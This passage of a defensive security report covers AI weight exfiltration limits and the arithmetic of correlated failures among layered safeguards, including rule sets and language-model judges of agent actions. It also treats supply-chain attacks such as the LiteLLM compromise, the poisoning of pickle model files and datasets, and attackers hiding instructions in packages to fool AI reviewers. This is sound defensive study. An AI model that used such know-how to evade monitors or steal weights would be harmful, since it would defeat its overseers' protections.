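#### Encryption while the model is running

Companies routinely encrypt stored files, but a computer normally has to decrypt weights in memory to use them, and its administrator may then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor keep the decrypted data in an isolated area that the rest of the system, including the operating system, can't read. Before the weights arrive, the machine sends a key service a signed description of its hardware and software, a step called remote attestation. The service releases the decryption key only if the description matches an approved configuration.

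RAND's experts agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production. Oesch and colleagues describe several weaknesses. The CLKSCREW and Plundervolt attacks used processors' own power controls to cause errors that broke the isolation on Arm and Intel chips. Large models also need accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation. If attestation covers only the main processor, it provides no evidence about the accelerator, and weights may be exposed on the connection between the two chips.

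Oesch and colleagues focus mainly on devices such as drones and medical sensors, which an attacker can take away and examine. Guards make that harder in a data centre, but they don't help against someone who is allowed in. Attestation shows only that the software is the approved version, so it wouldn't detect a backdoor in that version. Encryption doesn't stop a customer from using a model's answers to train an imitation.

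Oesch and colleagues advise designers to expect that someone will extract at least part of the model from any device that attackers can physically obtain. They also advise asking what an attacker who has taken apart one device could do to the others. If all the devices share a password, the attacker may be able to do anything to them. Giving each device its own credentials limits the damage, even if every device runs the same model.

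#### Limits on outgoing traffic

The size of large models helps defenders in one way, because the weights take time to copy. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the network allows *r* bytes a second out, copying them takes *S*/*r* seconds. One terabyte takes about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes a second and 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second.

The slower rate helps only if someone is watching. With a daily check, an attacker limited to 1 megabyte a second can copy about 86 gigabytes, or 9% of the weights, before anyone looks. If nobody checks, the attacker has the whole model in less than two weeks. Nine days passed between the attackers' use of Binance's AI tool and the theft, which would have been long enough to copy 78% of the weights at this rate.

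An attacker can also shorten the transfer by compressing 16-bit weights to 4 bits each, which reduces a terabyte to 250 gigabytes and takes 2.9 days to send. The limit has to cover the whole zone, because if it applies to each server separately, ten servers can send the full terabyte in 28 hours. The limit gives small models little protection, since one with 8 billion weights at two bytes each can be sent in under four and a half hours.

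RAND found "heated debate" about such limits. Some experts thought companies could apply them without much harm to legitimate use, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. The answer probably depends on the product. A service limited to 1 megabyte a second could send about 500 text replies of 2,000 characters every second, but it couldn't stream much video. The limit also does little to protect training methods and other know-how, some of which can be given away in a brief conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

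The same reasoning applies to money. At Binance, 233 million units of the currency XRP left five wallets in four minutes, which gave staff almost no time to react. An hourly withdrawal cap enforced by the signing service would have given them more time. Muncaster reports that Binance has since strengthened the service's risk controls.

#### Which level developers meet

Outsiders have little public information for judging a frontier developer's security. The speaker in *Security* gives a personal estimate of the level developers have reached, because the actual level is "not publicly stated anywhere". The talk is undated, and a developer may have published more since. Anthropic's 2026 advice to assume a breach has already occurred is for organisations that deploy agents, and it doesn't show how well Anthropic protects its own weights.

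*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets a more detailed target for the highest security level. It is the first revision of a standard for data centres that face attacks from the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies, and publishing a standard doesn't by itself change that.

A buyer or regulator who hears that a company meets SL3 should ask which weights the claim covers, where every copy is, and who has tested whether one can be stolen. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes an attack exercise by an elite outside team with access to the design and code. A company that has completed this exercise should be able to describe the result in general terms without helping an attacker.

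### What divided access costs

Dividing access also slows work down. Suppose ten researchers each make three requests a day that need a second person's approval, and each request takes 15 minutes to approve. If they can't work while they wait, together they lose seven and a half hours a day, nearly one person's working day. Requiring approval for exports of weights but not for every experiment would avoid most of that delay. RAND expects SL4 to require much larger sacrifices in productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and its experts argued most about the measures that required the largest sacrifices.

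Dividing access also makes debugging harder. An engineer who can't log in to the serving zone may be unable to reproduce a fault that appears only with real customers' messages. At SL5, RAND would forbid connecting an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. The retailer can be less strict, letting an engineer in for an hour with a colleague's approval and recording what the engineer does. Pasquini and colleagues' design has a similar drawback, since each extra worker and proxy must be configured, and a mistake can open the path that the design was meant to close.

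People respond to these obstacles by asking for exceptions, and each exception adds an arrow to the map. If the retailer grants two a month and never removes them, it has 24 after a year, compared with about two at a time if each expires after 30 days. When staff keep renewing the same exception, the original rule probably blocks something they need, and the retailer should build a narrow, permanent route for it.

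## Measuring whether layered safeguards fail together

The retailer's payment assistant could have several safeguards, such as a spending limit, a second model that reviews each payment and a bookkeeper who approves unusual ones. Security engineers call this defence in depth. A bad payment goes through only if every layer misses it, so the protection depends on how often each layer fails and whether the layers fail on the same payments.

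### The arithmetic of independent layers

Layers miss independently if one layer's miss doesn't change the chance that another will miss too. The joint miss rate, the share of attacks that every layer misses, is then the product of their separate miss rates. If two independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both, and a third such layer cuts that to 0.1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this to ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

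Attackers can also try more than once. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, derives the chance *L* that at least one of *N* attempts gets past *n* layers, each of which misses with probability *p*:

1. One attempt gets past every layer with probability *p*ⁿ.
2. The layers stop that attempt with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ.
3. They stop all *N* attempts with probability (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ.
4. At least one attempt therefore succeeds with probability *L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ.

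If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, the chance that a single attempt gets past all of them, *p*ⁿ, is 0.001. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds, *L*, is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A fourth such layer would reduce *L* to about 10%, and the attacker would need 10,000 attempts to get back to 63%. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) concludes that a few more independent layers can make up for an enormous increase in attempts.

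The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, as well as the layers. If the layers return the same result each time, as fixed rules do, sending the same invoice 1,000 times amounts to one attempt. An attacker who learns from failure needs far fewer than 1,000 attempts. Lohn models an attacker for whom each layer stays broken once beaten. Getting past three layers then takes an average of *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* = 27 failed attempts.

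Those failures give the defender a chance to notice the attack. If staff have a 5% chance of detecting each one, all 27 go undetected 25% of the time. A fourth layer would reduce that to 16%, but doubling the detection rate to 10% would reduce it to 6%. Against this kind of attacker, the retailer may gain more from investigating blocked payments than from adding another check.

### Common-cause failure

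A common-cause failure happens when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* distinguishes the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. For example, two pressure sensors can break down separately, but both will miss high pressure if dirt blocks the pipe fitting they share. Finding coupling factors means looking for what the safeguards have in common, such as their design, software, staff, procedures or location.

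The retailer's map of components already shows some ways its safeguards could fail together. If the reviewing model receives its requests through the same gateway as the assistant, whoever controls the gateway can rewrite both the reviewer's verdict and the assistant's answer. A spending limit inside the payment system doesn't have this weakness.

The beta factor is a simple way to put a number on the problem. According to ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, it is the share of a component's failure rate that comes from common causes. Applied to *n* layers with the same miss rate *p*, it gives a joint miss rate of roughly

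β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]ⁿ.

Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks and β is 10%. Two layers then both miss 1.8% of attacks, compared with 1% if they failed independently, and three all miss 1.1%, compared with 0.1%. Adding layers can't bring the rate below 1%, because the common cause defeats every layer in 1% of attacks. Against three such layers, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. The model is crude, since it assumes that a common cause always defeats every layer and never just two of three, but it shows that a small overlap can make the combined miss rate much higher than the product of the individual rates.

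### Programs that different people wrote

Developers of critical software once hoped to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

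The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if their failures were independent. That excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

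Using students from two universities didn't help, since every shared fault the researchers had found by then affected programs from both. For example, more than one student checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately get the same parts wrong. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless, and they warned that their result came from a single application.

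Later work made independence look harder to achieve and to prove. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent shared failures. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Some proponents of voting criticised the 1986 experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of misstating what it had done.

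Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Forty-eight programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, against a predicted 115. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged 173 failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, which voting can't correct when most of the programs voting share it.

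Using different models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs from different models gave 43–44% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, compared with less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

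Models that judge text share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the effective number of votes gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Going from five judges to nine added only 0.22 effective votes. A retailer that replaced its one reviewing model with such a panel of nine would get about as much information as two independent models would provide.

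### Rules and model judges for agent actions

Kohli's judges all worked in the same general way. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared model judges with a very different kind of check, a set of fixed rules. The test used 1,119 labelled actions that an agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a database. The right verdict was to block 560 of them, allow 379 and issue a warning for 180. One layer consisted of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The other four layers were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

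Yang summarises each combination as a number of equivalent layers:

*n*ₑ = ln *P* / ln *g*.

Here *P* is the observed joint miss rate, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The result is the number of independent layers, each missing at rate *g*, that would give the same joint miss rate. Two independent layers score 2, and two layers that miss exactly the same cases score 1. If one layer misses every case the other misses and some more, the score is slightly above 1.

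The rules missed 13.4% of the actions they should have blocked, and Opus missed 10.5%. Together they missed 7 of 560, so *P* is 0.0125. The geometric mean is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, which gives

*n*ₑ = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 = 2.06.

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% and together missed 29 of 560, so *P* is 0.0518 and *g* is 0.105:

*n*ₑ = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.105 = 1.32.

| Pair | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed | Equivalent layers (95% interval) |
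|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 1.4%, about 8 cases | 1.3%, 7 cases | 2.06 (1.72–2.48) |
| Haiku and Opus | 1.1%, about 6 cases | 5.2%, 29 cases | 1.32 (1.16–1.49) |

The other pairs followed the same pattern: pairing the rules with any one judge gave scores between 1.80 and 2.13, and pairing two judges gave scores between 1.21 and 1.57. Using a second judge from another company made little difference. A DeepSeek model paired with each of the other judges scored between 1.31 and 1.43. Some of the overlap occurs because certain actions are hard for every judge, but Yang's estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%, depending on the measure of difficulty.

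A layer's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to a stack. Yang tried an extra set of rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter of two scoring methods. But adding these rules to any stack of three judges caught no cases that the judges had missed.

#### How far the result carries

Yang detected no correlation between the failures of rules and judges, but the data were too sparse to establish independence under a test whose limits Yang had set in advance.

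The test conditions also favoured the rules. Yang had developed the rule layer, and its developers had tuned it on one of the three sets of actions and added rules after seeing cases from another. The rules missed 46 of the 87 actions (52.9%) in the third set, which covered cloud permissions, databases and other areas they did not target. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently. On a set of scripts from an outside team, where every layer missed most cases, the rule-and-judge pairs scored only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

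Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks. A real attacker would look for the few cases that both layers miss, and Yang warns against treating a score near 2 as protection from such an attack. The 7 misses in 560 describe this collection of actions, so the retailer shouldn't use them to predict how often a determined attacker would succeed.

Five of Yang's conclusions also changed depending on whether an escalation, in which a layer refers an action to a person, counted as a catch. GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if escalations counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. As a fourth judge alongside the three Claude models, it caught 21 more cases with escalations counted and 13 more without. Counting an escalation as a catch makes sense only if someone is available to review the action before it takes effect.

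### Two approvals and one leak

The same arithmetic applies to two-person approval. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of stealing any one approver's credential. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing both in a year is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, or once in 2,500 years. But if both approvers keep backup credentials in the same folder, and the whole 2% risk comes from a leak of that folder, one leak exposes both credentials. The chance of losing both is then 2%, which is 50 times as high, and the second approval gives no extra protection against theft.

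Most real cases fall between these two. The next table keeps each credential's risk at 2% and varies how much of that risk comes from the shared folder.

| Share of each credential's risk that comes from the folder | Chance of losing both in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.23% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| All | 2% |

At 10%, adding a third approver who uses the same folder would reduce the chance of losing every credential only from 0.23% to 0.20%. Keeping two approvers but removing the backups from the folder would reduce it to about 0.03%.

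The figures for separate thefts are somewhat too high, because the attacker has to hold both credentials while both still work. Frequently replacing credentials makes that less likely, but it doesn't help much against a leak that exposes two working credentials at once. The retailer should also check for other things the approvers share, such as an administrator who can reset both credentials. At Binance, the attackers used a single internal AI tool in taking over two wallet engineers' computers.

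### Choosing layers by what they add

Suppose the retailer tests its reviewing model on 200 bad payments, and it misses 20. A second model misses 18, but it catches 5 of the first model's 20 misses. A set of rules that compares payments with orders and deliveries misses 60, but it catches 14 of those 20. The second model is much better than the rules on its own, but adding it to the first model would leave 15 misses, while adding the rules would leave 6.

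False alarms combine in the opposite way, because any one layer can stop a good payment. Three layers that each wrongly stop 5% of good payments would together stop about 14% if their errors were independent.

Measuring layers separately or in pairs is useful for choosing candidates but can't replace a test of the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for two layers that check the same input. If their miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the joint miss rate is

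*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Two layers that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.3, therefore miss 3.7% together. The formula does not apply when one layer changes what the next one receives, as may happen in a working system. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, the system refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% implied by measuring the safeguards separately.

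The retailer could choose its layers as follows:

1. Collect good and bad payments from its own business, including kinds that nobody used to write the rules or tune the models. The collection has to be large, since a stack that misses 1% of bad payments would still catch all of a random 300 about 5% of the time.
2. Decide whether an escalation counts as a catch, based on whether someone will review it before the money leaves.
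3. Run every candidate layer on the same payments, and record each verdict with the exact model version that gave it. In Yang's study, a different version of Opus from the one requested answered 50 of 112 batches.
4. List the bad payments that the current stack misses. Choose the candidate that catches most of them at an acceptable cost in money, delay and false alarms.
5. Check the component map for anything the new layer shares with the others, such as a gateway, build server or administrator, and separate them where possible.
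6. Test the assembled stack on payments that played no part in the choice. Then have people who know its design try to get a bad payment through.
7. Repeat the tests whenever a model or rule changes, and consider removing any layer that no longer catches anything the others miss.

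## Taking in outside code, data and models

The retailer did not write most of what its assistants run on. The gateway software, the libraries beneath it, the base model's weights and any dataset it buys come from people whose computers it can't inspect, and any of these components may arrive already compromised. An intake procedure is a set of checks that a component must pass before anyone uses it. The retailer's could run in this order:

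1. Record the component in a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the software, models and datasets in a product.
2. Choose the source, checking that the name is spelled correctly and that the publisher is the expected one.
3. Pin the exact version and store its cryptographic hash, so that any change to the files shows up.
4. Wait until the version has been public for some days.
5. Inspect it on an isolated machine that holds no real credentials.
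6. Copy the approved files to an internal store, and let build servers install only from there.
7. Go through steps 3 to 6 again for every update, looking mainly at what has changed.

In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the open-source AI gateway, and several of these steps would have kept them out.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The attack started with a different product, Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for known flaws. Many projects run it automatically on their build servers. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, describes the intrusion in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub, a site that hosts code, and stole a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some, which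 still worked. On 19 March the attackers used these to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The malware copied any secrets it could find and let the normal scan finish, so users saw the output they expected.

LiteLLM's build process ran the scanner Trivy without pinning its version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, describe two further weaknesses: all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing releases. A compromised scanner could therefore read the token that let LiteLLM publish on PyPI, the Python Package Index.

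On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They didn't change the source code on GitHub. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that looked like one of the company's own. Version 1.82.8 also contained a .pth file. Python can run code in such files every time it starts, so the malware ran even if no program used LiteLLM (Mozilla.ai, *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*).

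If the retailer's build server had installed version 1.82.8 that morning, the attackers would have obtained every credential stored on it. No other component on the retailer's map has a larger reach.

#### Estimating how many installs were unpinned

PyPI's *Incident Report* puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes. The first user report came after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI took most of the remaining time to act on it. Before the quarantine, people and build servers downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times.

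PyPI used this number to estimate how many installs take whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, and a week has 10,080 minutes, so 17 million a week is about 1,700 a minute. The calculation is then:

- expected installs of any version in 152 minutes: 1,700 × 152 = 258,400;
- share that received a malicious version: 119,000 / 258,400 = 46%.

An assumption of 15 million installs a week gives 53%, and 20 million gives 39%, close to PyPI's published range of 40 to 50%. The estimate counts downloads, not computers or companies, so a build server that reinstalls its software 50 times a day counts 50 times. Such servers may pin versions more or less often than people do.

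LiteLLM reported in its notice that the packages were live for only about 40 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with PyPI's count of 119,000 downloads, which would mean nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate for all versions together. PyPI also runs the servers that delivered the files, so its longer figure is safer to plan with.

#### How much the attackers took

In August 2026 the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack might have exposed more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that another company, Hudson Rock, found an archive of 433,909 stolen files, of which 118,829 were memory or log dumps from build machines. The 434,000 figure therefore looks like a count of files, and one pipeline can leave many files.

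The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) adds that CloudSEK's totals are not a count of victims. They also do not isolate LiteLLM. Corgea (2026) cites a separate analysis that found 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations, but it covers the attackers' whole campaign from 19 to 24 March, including the days when only Trivy and other projects were spreading the malware. It is reasonable to infer that about 2,000 organisations lost at least one secret in the campaign, but how many lost one through LiteLLM is unknown.

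### Pinning versions and checking hashes

Pinning stops a build from picking up a new release just because it exists. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package containing the gateway and everything it needs, pinned its dependencies, and customers who ran it escaped the attack. In a Python project, a pinned entry looks like this:

```
litellm==1.82.6 --hash=sha256:<hash of the approved file>
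```

The installer uses the version number to choose which release to fetch. It rejects the file if its contents don't match the hash, even if the name and version number match the ones requested.

A project also has to pin its indirect dependencies, the packages that its packages need. LiteLLM warned that some users had received the malicious versions through agent frameworks that installed LiteLLM without notifying them. A tool can write the full list of dependencies to a lock file. When Willison locked two packages, the file ran to 519 lines, too long to maintain by hand. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not produce a proper lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

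On GitHub, a project's owner can move a version tag such as "0.34" to different code. Besides publishing a new version of Trivy, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of a companion package that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. They copied the author, message and dates of each original release, so the history looked normal, and GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the moved tags. A project that had pinned a tag years earlier received the malware on its next build. Aqua Security now tells users to pin to a full commit hash, which GitHub computes from the code and its history, so different code can't have the same one.

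Pinning does not help if the approved version is already malicious, and someone has to keep updating the pins or the system will run old software with known flaws. Many teams use a bot to propose these updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by He and colleagues, which found that 56% of the schedules for one such bot checked for updates daily. Other software then accepted about 8% of the bot's proposals automatically. Even if a team pins its versions, daily checks and automatic acceptance may lead it to install a malicious release on the day it appears.

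### Waiting before installing a new version

A waiting period closes that gap. Suppose the retailer only installs releases that are at least three days old. The malicious LiteLLM releases were available for two and a half hours, so a build on 24 March would have skipped them and used an older version. The same would have happened on 27 March, when malicious releases of another Python package, telnyx, were available for 3 hours 42 minutes. A waiting period at LiteLLM itself would probably have kept out the new malicious version of Trivy, which was available for less than four hours. It would not have helped projects that used the moved tags, because those tags carried old version numbers.

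Other attacks have been similarly short. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. In November 2025, the engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks, eight of which had lasted less than a week, according to Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). Woodruff calculated that a 14-day wait would have stopped nine of the ten.

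Both samples include only discovered attacks and over-represent those that made the news. An attack that stays hidden for a year is less likely to be in either, so the figures are weak evidence about patient attackers. GitHub acknowledges that waiting gives little protection against a dormant backdoor.

#### When a fix is urgent

The main drawback of waiting is that known flaws stay unpatched longer. In April 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw in LiteLLM that let an attacker send commands to its database without logging in. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) reports a targeted attack on the flaw 36 hours after the disclosure. A retailer that applied its three-day rule to the fix would have left its gateway vulnerable for another 36 hours after attacks began.

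Let *m* be the probability that an update is malicious and that somebody exposes it during the wait. Let *v* be the probability that an attacker exploits the old version in the same period. If the two losses would be about equal, waiting is worthwhile when *m* is greater than *v*. A routine update fixes no security flaw, so delaying it adds nothing to *v*, and even a tiny *m* justifies the wait. For a publicly known flaw in an internet-facing gateway, *v* could easily be several per cent, and the retailer should install the fix at once.

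Supporters of waiting periods therefore let security updates skip the wait. Since July 2026, GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, has by default waited three days before proposing other updates but still proposes security fixes immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The exemption solves most of the problem, but a security fix is also new code that few people have examined. An attacker who controls a maintainer's account could hide malware in a fix for a real or invented flaw, and careful users would be among the first to install it.

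A careless bypass can also let in more than the fix. PyPI shows how to set the waiting period to zero for a single command in pip, Python's standard installer, but the setting applies to everything that command installs, which may include a brand-new release of an indirect dependency. Another installer, uv, can exempt one named package. The retailer should limit each bypass to one exact version, have a second person compare it with the previous version, and test it in isolation for an hour or two. Meanwhile, the retailer can often reduce *v* in another way, such as by disconnecting the gateway from the internet.

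#### Whether waiting works if everyone does it

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to install the malware first and be harmed by it. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) also doubts that Woodruff's figures would hold if everyone waited. The LiteLLM case gives this objection some support. Mozilla.ai relays the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that people found the malware only because a bug in it crashed a machine. The crash would not have happened if nobody had installed the package.

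Security researchers can also find malware before it has a victim, because they regularly scan new packages on PyPI. Reports from trusted researchers triggered the automatic quarantine of telnyx. The more detection depends on scanning, the better waiting works when everyone does it. But attackers will adapt, for example by making malware stay inactive for a week, so waiting will probably protect the retailer less often than past incidents suggest. It is still worthwhile for routine updates, because delaying them does very little harm.

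The free-rider essay proposes that registries delay every release before the public can install it. The Debian project, which maintains a free operating system, already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A delay at the registry would give scanners time to check each release before anyone installs it. It would also protect a developer who installs LiteLLM by hand on a laptop, where a waiting period set in the project's files has no effect. The retailer can get much of this benefit now by enforcing the wait in its internal store.

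By April 2026 the main installers for Python and JavaScript supported waiting periods, but few projects had turned them on. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 of them, or 9%, had adopted its waiting period in the first ten months. Most of the settings they included were for seven days. Another project had misspelled the setting's name and so had no delay. Warnings from automatic checking tools prompted more than half of the adoptions made purely for security, which suggests that a default or a warning reaches more teams than advice does.

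### Inspecting a package

The LiteLLM malware was only in the packages on PyPI, so reading the source code on GitHub would not have revealed it. The retailer should therefore download the package, unpack it without installing it, and compare its contents with the source code for the same version. For version 1.82.8, this comparison would have shown an extra .pth file. After the attack, LiteLLM's maintainers made the same comparison for earlier releases back to version 1.78.0.

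This check finds only differences between the source and the package. If an attacker has changed the source code, or has compromised a build server that others trust to turn source into packages, the two may match or differ in ways that look legitimate. The next section covers provenance records, which describe how a release was built and help with this problem.

The retailer can also install the package on a disposable machine that contains fake credentials, and check whether it reads them or contacts an unexpected address. Either behavior is strong evidence that the package is malicious, but a clean result is only weak evidence that it is safe. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* describes malware that looks for signs of a real developer's computer, such as plausible usernames and old files, before it does anything. Some packages download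 their harmful part later from a server that the attacker controls. Some attackers split the attack among several packages that look harmless individually.

AWS also expects attackers to hide instructions in packages to fool AI reviewers. If a language model reads new packages for the retailer, the retailer should treat the packages' text as untrusted and not let the model approve anything by itself.

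Anything new that an update adds deserves the closest review. In March 2026, attackers who had taken over the account of a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week, added a dependency containing malware. A reviewer who asked why a minor update needed another package might have caught it.

Coding agents create another problem at the second step of the procedure, choosing a source. A model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can register that name and wait for someone to install it. The retailer's agents should be able to install packages only from the internal store. If a package isn't there, the agent's request should go to a person.

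If the store copies every new release immediately, it may keep a malicious version long after PyPI has removed the original. So the retailer should check everything in the store against public lists of malicious packages each day and block any match.

### Model files that run code

Loading a downloaded model can run an attacker's code before anyone uses the model. Many older models for PyTorch use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file carries out its instructions for rebuilding an object, which can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. The NCSC warns that an attacker can exploit a model file in this way without altering the model, and advises scanning pickle files from public hubs.

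Scanners look for dangerous function calls, but attackers have evaded these checks. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. The attackers had deliberately damaged the models' pickle files. Python ran the malicious instructions at the start of each file before it reached the damage, while the hub's scanning tool failed on the damaged files and did not flag them.

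Hugging Face developed the safetensors format so that programs could load model weights without running code from the file. A safetensors file starts with a short header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers, which the program copies into memory. PyTorch has also tightened its own loader, which since version 2.6 in January 2025 has by default accepted only weights and a few other simple types. But researchers found that this restriction could be bypassed in earlier versions even when users had turned it on. Safetensors is the better choice because it doesn't depend on a filter for dangerous instructions.

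If the retailer needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, it can load the file on a disposable machine with no network connection, save the weights as safetensors, and delete the machine. Malware on that machine could still change the weights during conversion, so the new file needs the same tests as any other downloaded model.

Safetensors protects only the loading of weights. A model's folder may also contain Python code that defines an unusual architecture, and the widely used Transformers library will run that code if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. The retailer should leave this option off unless someone has read the code and pinned that version. A backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers, so a safetensors file can contain one as easily as a pickle file can.

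### Model names and signatures

Programs often fetch a model by its title and its author's name, but neither proves who uploaded it. The NCSC cites researchers who altered a language model to give false answers, disguised it as a popular model and uploaded it to a public hub.

An attacker can also take over a name that a real author has given up. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and publish a new model at the old address. Programs that still used that address would then download the new model. Unit 42 registered some abandoned names and got its own code to run in Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which still offered the original models. Pinning the model's commit hash prevents this, since the new account has no version with that hash and the download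 fails. Keeping an internal copy also prevents it, and keeps the assistant running if an author deletes a model.

A digital signature answers a different question, which is whether the files come from the publisher the retailer expects. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, working with companies including Google and Nvidia, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. It works roughly as follows:

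1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest, using either a private key or a verified online identity.
3. The user's software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.
4. It then checks the signature against the identity that the user has specified.

The fourth step can fail if the retailer accepts a valid signature from anyone, because an attacker can sign a malicious model under their own name. Even the publisher's signature shows only that someone with control of the publisher's signing identity approved these exact files, not that the model is safe, and an attacker may have that control. A stored hash is enough to detect changes to a model that the retailer has already approved. The signature is most useful when the retailer first downloads a model or a new version,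 because there is no earlier hash to compare against.

### Datasets whose contents can change

Some large datasets are lists of web addresses from which users download the images or pages themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can change such a dataset after its publication without access to the list. Owners of some listed domains had let their registrations expire, so anyone could buy those domains and serve different images at the same addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images with captions.

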